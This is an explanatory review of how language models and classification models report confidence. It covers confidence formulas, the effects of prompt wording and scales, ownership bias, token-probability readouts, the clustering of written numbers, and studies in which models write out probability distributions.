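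The choice of formula would affect what a program does. With a cutoff of 0.6, the support message goes to a person if the formula gives a confidence of 0.596, and straight to the technical team if it gives 0.76. On a two-option question, a confidence of 0.8 requires a top probability of 0.90 under the first formula and about 0.97 under the entropy formula.

The formulas also differ in how they measure uncertainty. The top-probability formula uses only the largest probability, so it gives 0.40 both to an answer split 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and to one split 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy formula gives the first about 0.39 and the second about 0.14, so an answer split between two options scores as much more confident than one where the remainder is divided equally between two other options.

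### The "83% confidence, 19% accuracy" headline

Nine days after Jev's launch, a newsletter ran the headline "The Dark Side of Jev: 83% Confidence, 19% Accuracy!" A limited search did not find the test behind these figures, so the type of question, the number of options and the difficulty of the task are unknown. In *The Dark Side of Jev*, AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar (2026) write that the model "hands you a probability" for each option and that all three question types return an answer with "a confidence number attached to it", so the 83% could have been a probability or the confidence field.

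If the 0.83 was an average top probability and the 19% accuracy describes the same answers, Jev was overconfident by 64 percentage points. If the 0.83 was an average of the Choice confidence field, the overconfidence would be at least as large, because under the top-probability formula an average confidence of 0.83 means an average top probability of at least 0.83, and about 0.92 if every question had two options.

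With many options, the entropy formula can give a confidence above the top probability, but not by enough to explain the gap between the reported confidence and accuracy. Entropy (H) is never less than ln(1/p_max), where p_max is the top probability, so p_max is at least e^(−H). With Jev's maximum of 255 options, an average confidence of 0.83 means an average entropy of 0.17 × ln(255) ≈ 0.94, and so an average top probability of at least 0.39, which is still twice the reported accuracy.

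The difficulty of the task doesn't explain the gap either. An accuracy of 19% would be nearly twice the chance rate with ten options and well below it with two, but a calibrated model gives lower probabilities on a harder task. The gap therefore shows miscalibration if both figures describe the same Choice answers and the answer key is correct. It could be misleading if, for instance, someone averaged the confidence over a few striking mistakes and the accuracy over the whole test. Until the original test is found, the headline is weak evidence about Jev.

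Rao and Callison-Burch document a failure of similar size in more detail than the headline gives. In ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, human raters scored six traits from 1 to 5. Jev's Choice confidence was 0.75 or higher on 196 judgments of these traits, and 87.2% of those judgments differed from the human label. The question had six options, including "cannot assess", so the top probability was at least about 0.79 for each of the 196.

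Those answers were badly overconfident as predictions of the raters' scores, but Jev still ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did (its correlation with the raters' average was 0.48, the same as the correlation between the two raters). When Jev's score was wrong, it was too low 99.5% of the time. The raters had trained to judge pupils in grades 8 to 12 who were learning English, whereas Jev had only short level descriptions and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility". In one case, both raters put an essay's grammar at level 2, and Jev chose level 1 with a confidence of 0.95.

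Five judges, including two versions of Jev, had accuracies between 13% and 30%. Adding one level to every score raised each judge's accuracy, to between 47% and 60%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges lacked the raters' conventions, though they can't rule out other causes, such as a general tendency to avoid top marks. The raters themselves chose exactly the same level only 51.4% of the time, so a top probability of 0.79 or more would have been too high for most of these labels anyway.

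### Does the field identify the errors?

A number that isn't a probability can still put the doubtful answers at the bottom of a list. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on seven sets of texts with ratings on ordered levels. The table shows how often Jev's Choice answers were wrong at fairly low and at high confidence. (An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.)

| Rated texts | Wrong at confidence 0.25–0.5 | Wrong at confidence 0.75 or higher | AUROC |
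|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 86% | 87% | 0.49 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 63% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 59% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 55% | 41% | 0.64 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 44% | 14% | 0.70 |
| Replies in fact-based chats (USR-TC) | 47% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Replies in chats between personas (USR-PC) | 42% | 19% | 0.63 |

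Outside the essays, the confidence field is modestly useful. The Decider's field did slightly better on most of the same six sets, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.78, but it also failed on the essays, where its AUROC was 0.52. When every question has the same number of options, ranking answers by top probability would give almost the same order as ranking them by confidence, because the formula preserves order. The order can change when the number of options varies. For example, a top probability of 0.85 on a two-option question gives a confidence of 0.70, while 0.82 on a ten-option question gives 0.80.

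The confidence field can fail on one criterion without this showing in the results for the whole set. Jev's AUROC for the long answers was 0.70 overall but 0.41 on factual correctness, where its wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Of its 59 verdicts on how engaging the persona-chat replies were, 83% were wrong at a mean confidence of 0.72. Jev's ratings were too low on average for every criterion with an AUROC below 0.45. Rao and Callison-Burch picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the pattern still needs to be tested.

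The study reports no calibration error for the ordered ratings, but the confidence formula limits how often calibrated answers can be wrong. A confidence of 0.75 means a top probability of about 0.81 with four options and 0.79 with six, so calibrated answers in the high-confidence column would be wrong at most about a fifth of the time. The error rates for whole dialogues and assistant replies were 41%, about twice that, so Jev was overconfident on those ratings, judged by the human labels. Its probabilities were much better calibrated on two sets of yes/no criteria, for chemistry answers and health advice, with an ECE between 0.056 and 0.096. These differences fit the argument in *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) that calibration depends on the user's data as well as the model.

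### Confident errors that other models repeat

Asking a language model to judge the same text may not catch Jev's most confident mistakes, because the model may make them too. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong Choice answers on which Jev was most confident from each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

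Some repetition would occur by chance, especially if all the judges tend to rate too low. To estimate this, the researchers measured how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. This baseline was 50.3%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. The original three models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

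Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were cases where the raters disagreed with each other. Disagreement can't explain all the errors, because the models also shared some where the raters were unanimous. For instance, the raters marked replies in some chats as using their fact well, even though there was no fact to use. Jev and the three language models all marked one such reply as failing, and a reader might agree with them.

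Even so, agreement between Jev and a language model is poor evidence that a confident answer is right, which weakens the support that TypeSafe's launch tests give Jev. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) reports that those tests measured agreement with GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 instead of correctness, and that the company had not published a calibration curve by September 19.

Shared errors also limit what a confidence cutoff can achieve. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept Jev's confident answers and sent the rest to one of the three language models. On most sets, such a system could match the best language model at less than half the cost. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cutoff. The fallback model can't correct Jev's confident errors because it never receives them, and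 it would probably give the same wrong answers if it did.

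## How much do wording, scale and readout change the number?

A decision model computes its confidence field from probabilities by a fixed rule. When a language model writes its confidence as text, no fixed rule determines the number, which can change with the wording of the request, the scale offered and the way a program reads the reply. Researchers have measured many of these changes, but several of their comparisons change two things at once.

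### "Probability" or "confidence", 0–1 or 0–100

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, testing 17 prompts on 11 models and ten question sets. The models, which include Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Wording | A "confidence score"; a confidence score that gives the probability of being correct; simply that probability |
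| Scale | 0 to 100%; 0 to 1; letters from E to A; words from "very low" to "very high" |
| Explanation | None; a note asking the model to consider the difficulty of the task, its own knowledge and other sources of doubt |
| Examples | None; one; five |

The paper shows the effect of each change in charts and states few sizes. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for a probability brought the largest improvement, while examples and combined prompts made calibration significantly worse. Larger models did best with a combination of probability wording, the explanation and five examples, which brought the average gap between confidence and accuracy down to 7 percentage points. Across all prompts, models with at least 70 billion parameters had a gap of about 10 points. (The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, so the difference of three points is only a rough guide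 to what the combination achieved.)

The main test of wording also changed the scale. The plain prompt asked for a confidence score as a percentage, and the "probability" version asked for a number between 0 and 1, so any difference between their results could come from the word or the range. Another group of prompts changed the wording and kept the 0–1 range, but the paper plots those results without giving the numbers.

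Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether written confidence was well calibrated. Yang and colleagues helped explain the disagreement by rerunning prompts from both sides. The prompt that asked for a "best guess" and the probability that it was correct gave better-calibrated numbers than the one that asked for an answer and "your confidence in this answer", especially on large models.

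Newer tests confirm that such choices matter, but the best prompt differs between them. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested prompts for models that grade other models' work, and found that a 0–100 range gave better calibration than 0–1. Asking how likely the answer was to be correct also worked better than asking how confident the model was. However, the better prompt also allowed the model to express uncertainty in its reasoning, so the wording may not explain all of the improvement.

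Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked for confidence scores using different ranges (0–1, 0–100% and 0–10) and different words ("probability", "certainty" and "confidence"). The scores' standard deviation averaged about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 when only the prompt for the answer varied. A spread of 0.09 is enough to move many answers across a cutoff of 0.8 or 0.9, but it doesn't show which version is closest to the truth.

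The number of steps on the scale also has an effect. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for answers and whole-number confidences, telling them that the bottom of the scale meant "no confidence" and the top "absolute certainty". They measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means no available information is lost.

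| Model | Scale 0–5 | Scale 0–20 | Scale 0–100 | Scale 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale, although the gain over 0–100 was only 0.03 to 0.07. Part of that gain may come from how it was measured. Dai and Wang converted every number to a 0–1 scale and counted those above a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95 as "high". Ten whole numbers on the 0–100 scale fall above 0.9, but only two on the 0–20 scale and one on the 0–5 scale, so the cutoff divides the answers differently on each scale. Dai and Wang leave an analysis without cutoffs to future work.

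The losses on the 60–100 scale are much larger. Models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. A 90 means 0.90 on a 0–100 scale, but (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75 on a 60–100 scale. A model that writes 90 on both scales therefore reports two different confidences, even though only the scale has changed.

### A percentage or a category

The form of the question can determine whether a model gives a confidence at all. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write programs that predict risk. In one task, the program had to help child-welfare staff judge the risk to a child if they did not investigate a report. Past records include children whose families received services after an investigation, and those services can lower the risk. A program trained on all the records can therefore underestimate the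 risk for children who receive no help.

In a follow-up, Zhang and Coston asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic which records they had used and how confident they were that this choice avoided the distortion. The models were rating their own method, not any child's risk. Zhang and Coston continued each conversation in two separate ways, one asking for a percentage and the other for a category from "Very confident" to "Not at all confident". In both, the model could answer "N/A" if the program made no attempt to avoid the distortion.

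| Reply to the percentage question | Reply to the category question | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage | A confidence category | 832 |
| N/A | A confidence category | 331 |
| N/A | N/A | 57 |
| N/A | Both "Not at all confident" and N/A | 36 |
| A percentage | N/A | 4 |

In 331 cases a model declined to give a percentage but chose a category, and the reverse happened only four times. Zhang and Coston caution that the questions differed in both wording and response options, so the result can't be attributed solely to the use of numbers or words. The percentage question explained "N/A" in a separate sentence, while the category question listed it directly after "Not at all confident". A model whose program ignored the problem could sensibly choose either option, and 36 replies gave both, which suggests that the two overlapped.

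The missing percentages would distort an average. Of the 410 programs that did not use a suitable method, 306 received "N/A" on the percentage question, compared with 104 of the 830 that did. The other 20 responses weren't labeled either way. Averaging the percentages would leave out most of the flawed programs, while averaging the categories would include many of them.

### Who appears to have given the answer

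A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Chat models receive text in a format that marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) studied this format in six open-weight models, using four-option questions from the MMLU knowledge test.

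The first comparison used the probabilities that each model gave the answer letters before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training worsened calibration, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average. Adding the chat format raised it by another 0.027.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then put each of the four options into the conversation in turn, either as the assistant's answer or in the user's message, and asked how confident the model was in it. They read the confidence as the probability the model assigned to "true" when checking the answer, as a written percentage, and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1. With these readouts, the chat format had no consistent effect of its own. It raised the ECE of the written percentages from 0.21 to 0.41 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and lowered it from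 0.65 to 0.51 for the smaller one.

Authorship had a more consistent effect. Confidence and ECE were higher when the option appeared as the assistant's answer, and the table shows by how much. The researchers also ran the comparison on GPT-5.2.

| Readout | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 | Extra ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.077 |
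| Written percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Seven labels | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.222 | 0.113 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the readout, when the options were shown as the assistant's, and from about 135% to 243% when they were shown as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model gives an answer higher confidence because it appears to have produced it. In ordinary use that would be reasonable, since if a model is right on 75% of questions, its choice of B is good evidence for B. But here the researchers had inserted every option, so the apparent choice was not evidence. The prompt for the assistant's version asked about "your answer", which suggests answer confidence, while the evaluation needed the probability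 that a given option was correct.

The design also favors any change that lowers confidence, because three-quarters of the options are wrong. However, the effect persisted in tests without a fixed list of options. On school mathematics problems, written percentages were 0.101 higher on average for answers shown as the assistant's, and the ECE was 0.080 higher. Presenting an answer as the user's may therefore be a useful way to reduce overconfidence, but the evidence doesn't show that the lower number is the model's "true" confidence.

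### Reading a probability from the output layer

A program can avoid the written number and read token probabilities instead. For an answer of several tokens, it works as follows.

1. The program gives the model the text that comes before the answer, such as the question and the word "Answer:".
2. The output layer produces a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).
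3. The program records the probability of the first token of the answer, adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the probability of the next one. It repeats this until the answer ends.
4. It combines the n recorded probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability that the model would write exactly this sequence. The geometric mean, (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n), removes the direct penalty for length.

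The geometric mean of the token probabilities is not the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a surname has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 1 and 1, because the rest of the name is certain once the model has started it. The model would write the name 20% of the time, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.2, or about 0.58. A one-token name with the same probability would score 0.20. The program can also score an answer that the model would never have written, because it supplies each token itself.

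A true/false check needs only one position. The program shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Xia and colleagues use the normalized probability of "True", which for two permitted replies is

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

P(True) is a token probability, although it looks like an event probability because it refers to a fixed statement, that the proposed answer is correct. It can therefore be close to 1 even when the model is far from sure of the answer. How well it works depends heavily on training. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, P(True) from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an ECE of 0.02 before chat training and 0.65 afterwards in the chat format.

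### The same answer in different contexts

Because every token probability depends on the text before it, one answer can have several token scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured how much this matters by holding constant each model's answer, its written confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was correct. For each of the 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, the researchers computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after three different texts.

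| Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The full request for a guess and its probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the model's turn | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The written confidence never changed, so its ECE was 0.433 and its AUROC 0.702 in every context. Its AUROC was higher than the token score's in the top two contexts and lower in the bottom one.

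The average ECE of the token score barely differs between the three rows because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the full request. Which context is better depends on how often the model is right, as a rough calculation with the two mean scores shows. At an accuracy of 0.6, the bare question's mean score of 0.149 is 0.45 too low, while the full request's mean of 0.732 is only 0.13 too high. At an accuracy of 0.3, the bare question's mean is 0.15 too low and the full request's is 0.43 too high.

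To compare the two kinds of confidence, the researchers subtracted the ECE of the token score from the ECE of the written number:

gap = ECE(written) − ECE(token)

A positive gap means that the token score is better calibrated. The gap changed by an average of 0.287 between the bare question and the full request, almost as much as its average size of 0.304 after the bare question. Its sign flipped in eight of the 20 combinations, and statistical noise could not explain any of the eight.

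Three of those changes occurred on the science questions in SciQ, for Llama-3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The written number was better calibrated than a token score taken from the bare question, but worse than one taken from the full request. When the researchers graded the same replies by requiring an exact match with a reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contained it or formed part of it, accuracy fell and the token score was better calibrated in both contexts.

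Asking for confidence was not the main reason for the change. With "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn, adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. The instruction probably makes short answers much more likely than full sentences, so the score depends less on style. Results were steadier on multiple-choice questions, where the choice of context had little effect on calibration for four of the five models and never changed which kind of confidence ranked the answers better.

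Other readout choices mattered less than the preceding text. When the token score was read after the bare question, using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the ECE gap by 0.054, and using a different grading rule changed it by 0.181. A study that reports a "token probability" without giving the preceding text therefore omits the choice with the largest effect.

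The researchers also varied the answer and asked the model to write a confidence for it. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the reference form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. Across all four sets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, and the two numbers were identical in 46% of the pairs. Rewording a correct answer could therefore change the confidence more than replacing a wrong answer with a correct one. Obviously unsuitable answers, taken from other questions, averaged 0.183, so the model did write lower confidences when the error was plain.

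### Why written numbers cluster

Models offered 101 values from 0 to 100 use few of them. In the tests by Dai and Wang, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 different values. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68%. Most of the numbers were multiples of five.

Part of the clustering near the top is justified, because these models answered between 68% and 81% of the questions correctly. But the numbers were still too high. When Gemini wrote 100, its answers were right 79% of the time, and when GPT-5.2 wrote 95, its answers were right 85% of the time.

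Habits of written language probably explain much of the preference for round numbers. People write 90 and 95 more often than 87 or 93, and a model trained on their text may learn to do the same. Dai and Wang tested this with unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers (19%) are multiples of five, but the models chose them in 58% to 68% of their answers. Between 9% and 21% of the answers were well outside the permitted range. These results are consistent with habit, but they don't show where the habit came from.

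The usual way of generating text, which always picks the most likely number, can exaggerate the clustering. If a model gives 95 a probability of 0.40, 90 a probability of 0.35 and 85 a probability of 0.25, the output will be 95 every time. But this can't be the main cause of the clustering, because 88% of GPT-5.2's confidence scores were still multiples of five when Dai and Wang sampled its replies at random from its own probabilities.

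Chat training may account for the high values. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe earlier research on the reward models that score a chat model's replies during this training. It found that reward models gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also mention that models may imitate the way people express certainty, and both explanations could hold.

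Clustering limits what a cutoff can do, and a finer scale doesn't help if the model uses little of it. No cutoff can select the more confident half of Gemini's answers, because 68% of them share the highest possible value. Even the strictest cutoff accepts all of those, and about a fifth of them are wrong. With GPT-5.2, changing the rule from "at least 95" to "above 95" would send another 42% of the answers for review.

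A cutoff is also specific to the conditions in which it was chosen. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the mean token score for the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full request, so a cutoff chosen with the bare question would accept far too many answers with the full request. The researchers also found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to the other.

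### People are sensitive to the format too

Response formats also affect human judgments. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson reported in 1999 that people's measured overconfidence depends on the response format. Dai and Wang cite other research in which the number of categories on a rating scale changed its reliability, and the limits of a scale pulled judgments toward particular values.

The format of a question can make a person appear overconfident. Suppose someone knows nothing about 100 statements, half of which are true. Asked for the chance that each statement is true, they say 0.4 for half of them and 0.6 for the rest, so their average of 0.5 matches the share that are true. If they must instead choose "true" or "false" and then give the chance that they are right, they choose "false" where they would have said 0.4, and report 0.6 every time. Only half their answers are right, so they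 appear overconfident by ten percentage points.

The same arithmetic would apply to a language model, but people and models could show similar sensitivity to format for different reasons. Dai and Wang point out that a model's numbers may also reflect how often particular numerals occur in its training text. A model may write "90%" partly because that number often follows similar words, whereas a person who says it may be rounding a vague feeling of certainty.

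## What happens when a model must spread probability over every answer?

A request for one answer and one number lets a model ignore every other possibility. Other prompts make it rate the alternatives too. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu compared three kinds of prompt, each of which also told the model to reason step by step. These are the versions for questions without a fixed list of answers:

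| Request | What the model writes | Number used as its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | A final answer and a number from 0 to 1 | That number |
| Top-k guesses, with k = 2 | Its two best guesses, each with the probability that it is correct | The higher number |
| Verbalized distribution | Fewer than five possible answers, always with "None of the above", and numbers that sum to 1 | The highest number |

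On multiple-choice questions, the options already cover every answer, so "None of the above" is unnecessary.

One of the paper's examples is a nine-option question about advertising rules. Asked for one answer, the model chose option I with a confidence of 0.98. Asked for two guesses, it gave option I 0.95 and option H 0.35, which add up to 1.30 although only one option can be right. Asked for a distribution, it gave option I 0.60, E 0.15 and H 0.10, and divided the other 0.15 among the remaining six. If option I is correct, 0.60 is the worst of the three confidences, with a squared error of 0.16 compared with 0.0004 for 0.98. Lower confidences improve a model's scores only if enough of its high-confidence answers were wrong.

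A distribution can also show what happens to an answer after the model switches to another one. In Kim and colleagues' study of updating, a model could switch from answer A to answer B, and its single confidence score then no longer described A. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses related prompts that ask for several weighted estimates to compare probabilities before and after new information.

### Where top-k elicitation came from

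Psychology experiments had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They asked five chat models factual questions, requesting one, two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess the model rated most probable. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE).

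| Question set | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

Extra guesses helped where the single confidence was far too high. On TriviaQA, where it was already accurate, they made calibration slightly worse.

Tian and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with one fitted number. If extra guesses help a model recognize its doubtful answers, their advantage should survive this adjustment. On SciQ it mostly didn't. Before the adjustment, four guesses gave every model a lower ECE than one guess did, by 0.09 to 0.17. After it, four guesses gave three models a better Brier score and two a worse one, and the average difference was almost zero. Much of the benefit on those questions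 therefore seems to have come from lower numbers overall. (The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, which can change with the prompt.)

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared top-k with four other prompts. Top-k did best on GPT-3.5, but no prompt was best in every case. Over five question sets, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.178 with top-k and 0.250 with a prompt that told it to reason step by step. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, its ECE was higher with top-k (0.196) than with step-by-step reasoning (0.101). Xiong and colleagues observed that with step-by-step reasoning, confidence stayed between 80% and 100% while accuracy rose, which narrowed the gap between the two.

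### From two guesses to a distribution

According to Wang, Ma and Liu, *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) was the first study of distributions that a model writes out, and it covered only closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers. Wang, Ma and Liu tested both closed and open questions. Their closed questions came from MedQA and the harder MedXpertQA, both medical, and from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Their open questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical cases. They gave the models no supporting documents for HotpotQA and kept only the 644 clinical cases that GPT-5 could solve.

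The table shows the average ECE for the four models in their main comparison.

| Model | Questions | One confidence | Top-k | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Closed | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-30B | Closed | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
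| Qwen3-4B | Closed | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |

The distribution gave the lowest error in every row, while average accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between the three prompts. The result also holds for newer models that reason at length before they answer. For GPT-5-mini, the average ECE over the five question sets fell from 0.154 with a single confidence score to 0.104 with a distribution.

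Calibration improved on average, but it sometimes worsened on easy questions. GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.045 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.564 to 0.290 on MedXpertQA, but on MedQA it rose from 0.053 to 0.073. DeepSeek-V3's ECE on MedQA more than tripled, from 0.029 to 0.096. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the MedQA questions correctly, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.06. Some of its confidences must therefore have been too low.

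Wang, Ma and Liu conclude that smaller models benefit more. In absolute terms, the ECE on closed questions did fall more for Qwen3-4B (by 0.223) than for GPT-4.1 (by 0.127), but it roughly halved for both. GPT-4.1's confidences also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC on closed questions rising from 0.648 to 0.760. Qwen3-4B's confidences mostly just became lower, and its AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670.

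Writing out a distribution takes more text than stating a single confidence, but it can save computation when a program combines several replies to the same question. Wang, Ma and Liu sampled up to 16 replies per question on MMLU-Pro and added up the confidences for each answer. Using distributions matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with roughly a sixth of the computation.

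### Training the model to report its doubt

Wang, Ma and Liu also trained three small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns from a numerical reward. They adapted a reward that Damani and colleagues had proposed:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence in the leading answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the leading answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

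p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence, c, equals the model's chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p². A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.20 if it reports 1. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. If the numbers in a distribution do not sum to 1, the reward is −1, the same as for a wrong answer given with complete certainty.

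Training narrowed the differences between the prompts, especially on the kind of question the models had trained on. After Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, its ECE there was 0.054 with a single confidence score, 0.045 with top-k and 0.029 with a distribution. On the clinical cases, which it had not trained on, the distribution's advantage was much larger, with ECEs of 0.454, 0.260 and 0.156 respectively.

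The reward depends only on the leading answer, so it does not directly teach the model how to divide the rest of the probability. Wang, Ma and Liu checked the whole distribution with the version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all options and runs from 0 to 2. Training improved Qwen3-4B's score on MedXpertQA from 1.190 to 1.124. Giving each of K options the same probability would score 1 − 1/K, which is always below 1, so on these hard questions the model's full distribution was worse than a uniform one both before and after training.

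### Why the numbers improve

Suppose a model rates three rival answers separately and gives them confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Only one can be right, but the numbers add up to 1.8. Normalization divides each number by the total:

0.9 / 1.8 = 0.50

0.6 / 1.8 ≈ 0.33

0.3 / 1.8 ≈ 0.17

The three answers stay in the same order, but how they rank against answers to other questions can change. If the model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on a second question, the total is already 1, so the leading answer keeps its 0.9. The leading answer to the first question also started at 0.9 but now has 0.50. A rule that lowered each confidence based only on its original value would have left the two equal.

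Asking for a distribution might therefore improve calibration because the model considers alternatives, because its numbers have to sum to 1, or because all its confidences become lower. Wang, Ma and Liu removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. In one version, the model rated every answer without having to make the ratings sum to a set total. In another, a program normalized those ratings afterwards. The table gives the ECE.

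| Model and questions | One confidence | Every answer rated, no required total | Ratings normalized by a program | Model must make them sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, closed | 0.263 | 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B, closed | 0.425 | 0.391 | 0.145 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 | 0.435 | 0.302 | 0.331 |

Rating the alternatives helped even when the ratings did not have to add up to a set total. Of the improvement from asking for a full distribution instead of a single confidence score, it accounts for less than a third on closed questions and more than half on open questions, although "None of the above" may be responsible for some of the effect on open questions.

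Asking a model to think about alternatives without rating them seems to do little for calibration. Wang, Ma and Liu tried a longer prompt that told the model to consider other approaches and list its uncertainties. GPT-4.1's ECE with this prompt was 0.301 on HotpotQA and 0.349 on the clinical cases, no better than with the short request for one confidence. Asking for more guesses didn't help much either. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with one guess for every option, compared with 0.091 when it gave a distribution.

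Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 does not force a model to lower its highest one, since 0.98 and 0.02 also sum to 1. The requirement has an effect only if the model treats the other answers as plausible. In the advertising example, the model's first attempt gave nothing to the five weakest options and added up to 0.90. Giving each of them 0.05 raised the total to 1.15, and cutting that to 0.02 each brought it to 1.00. The leading 0.60 never changed, so the model had already moderated its confidence before it corrected the arithmetic. One example can't show how often this happens.

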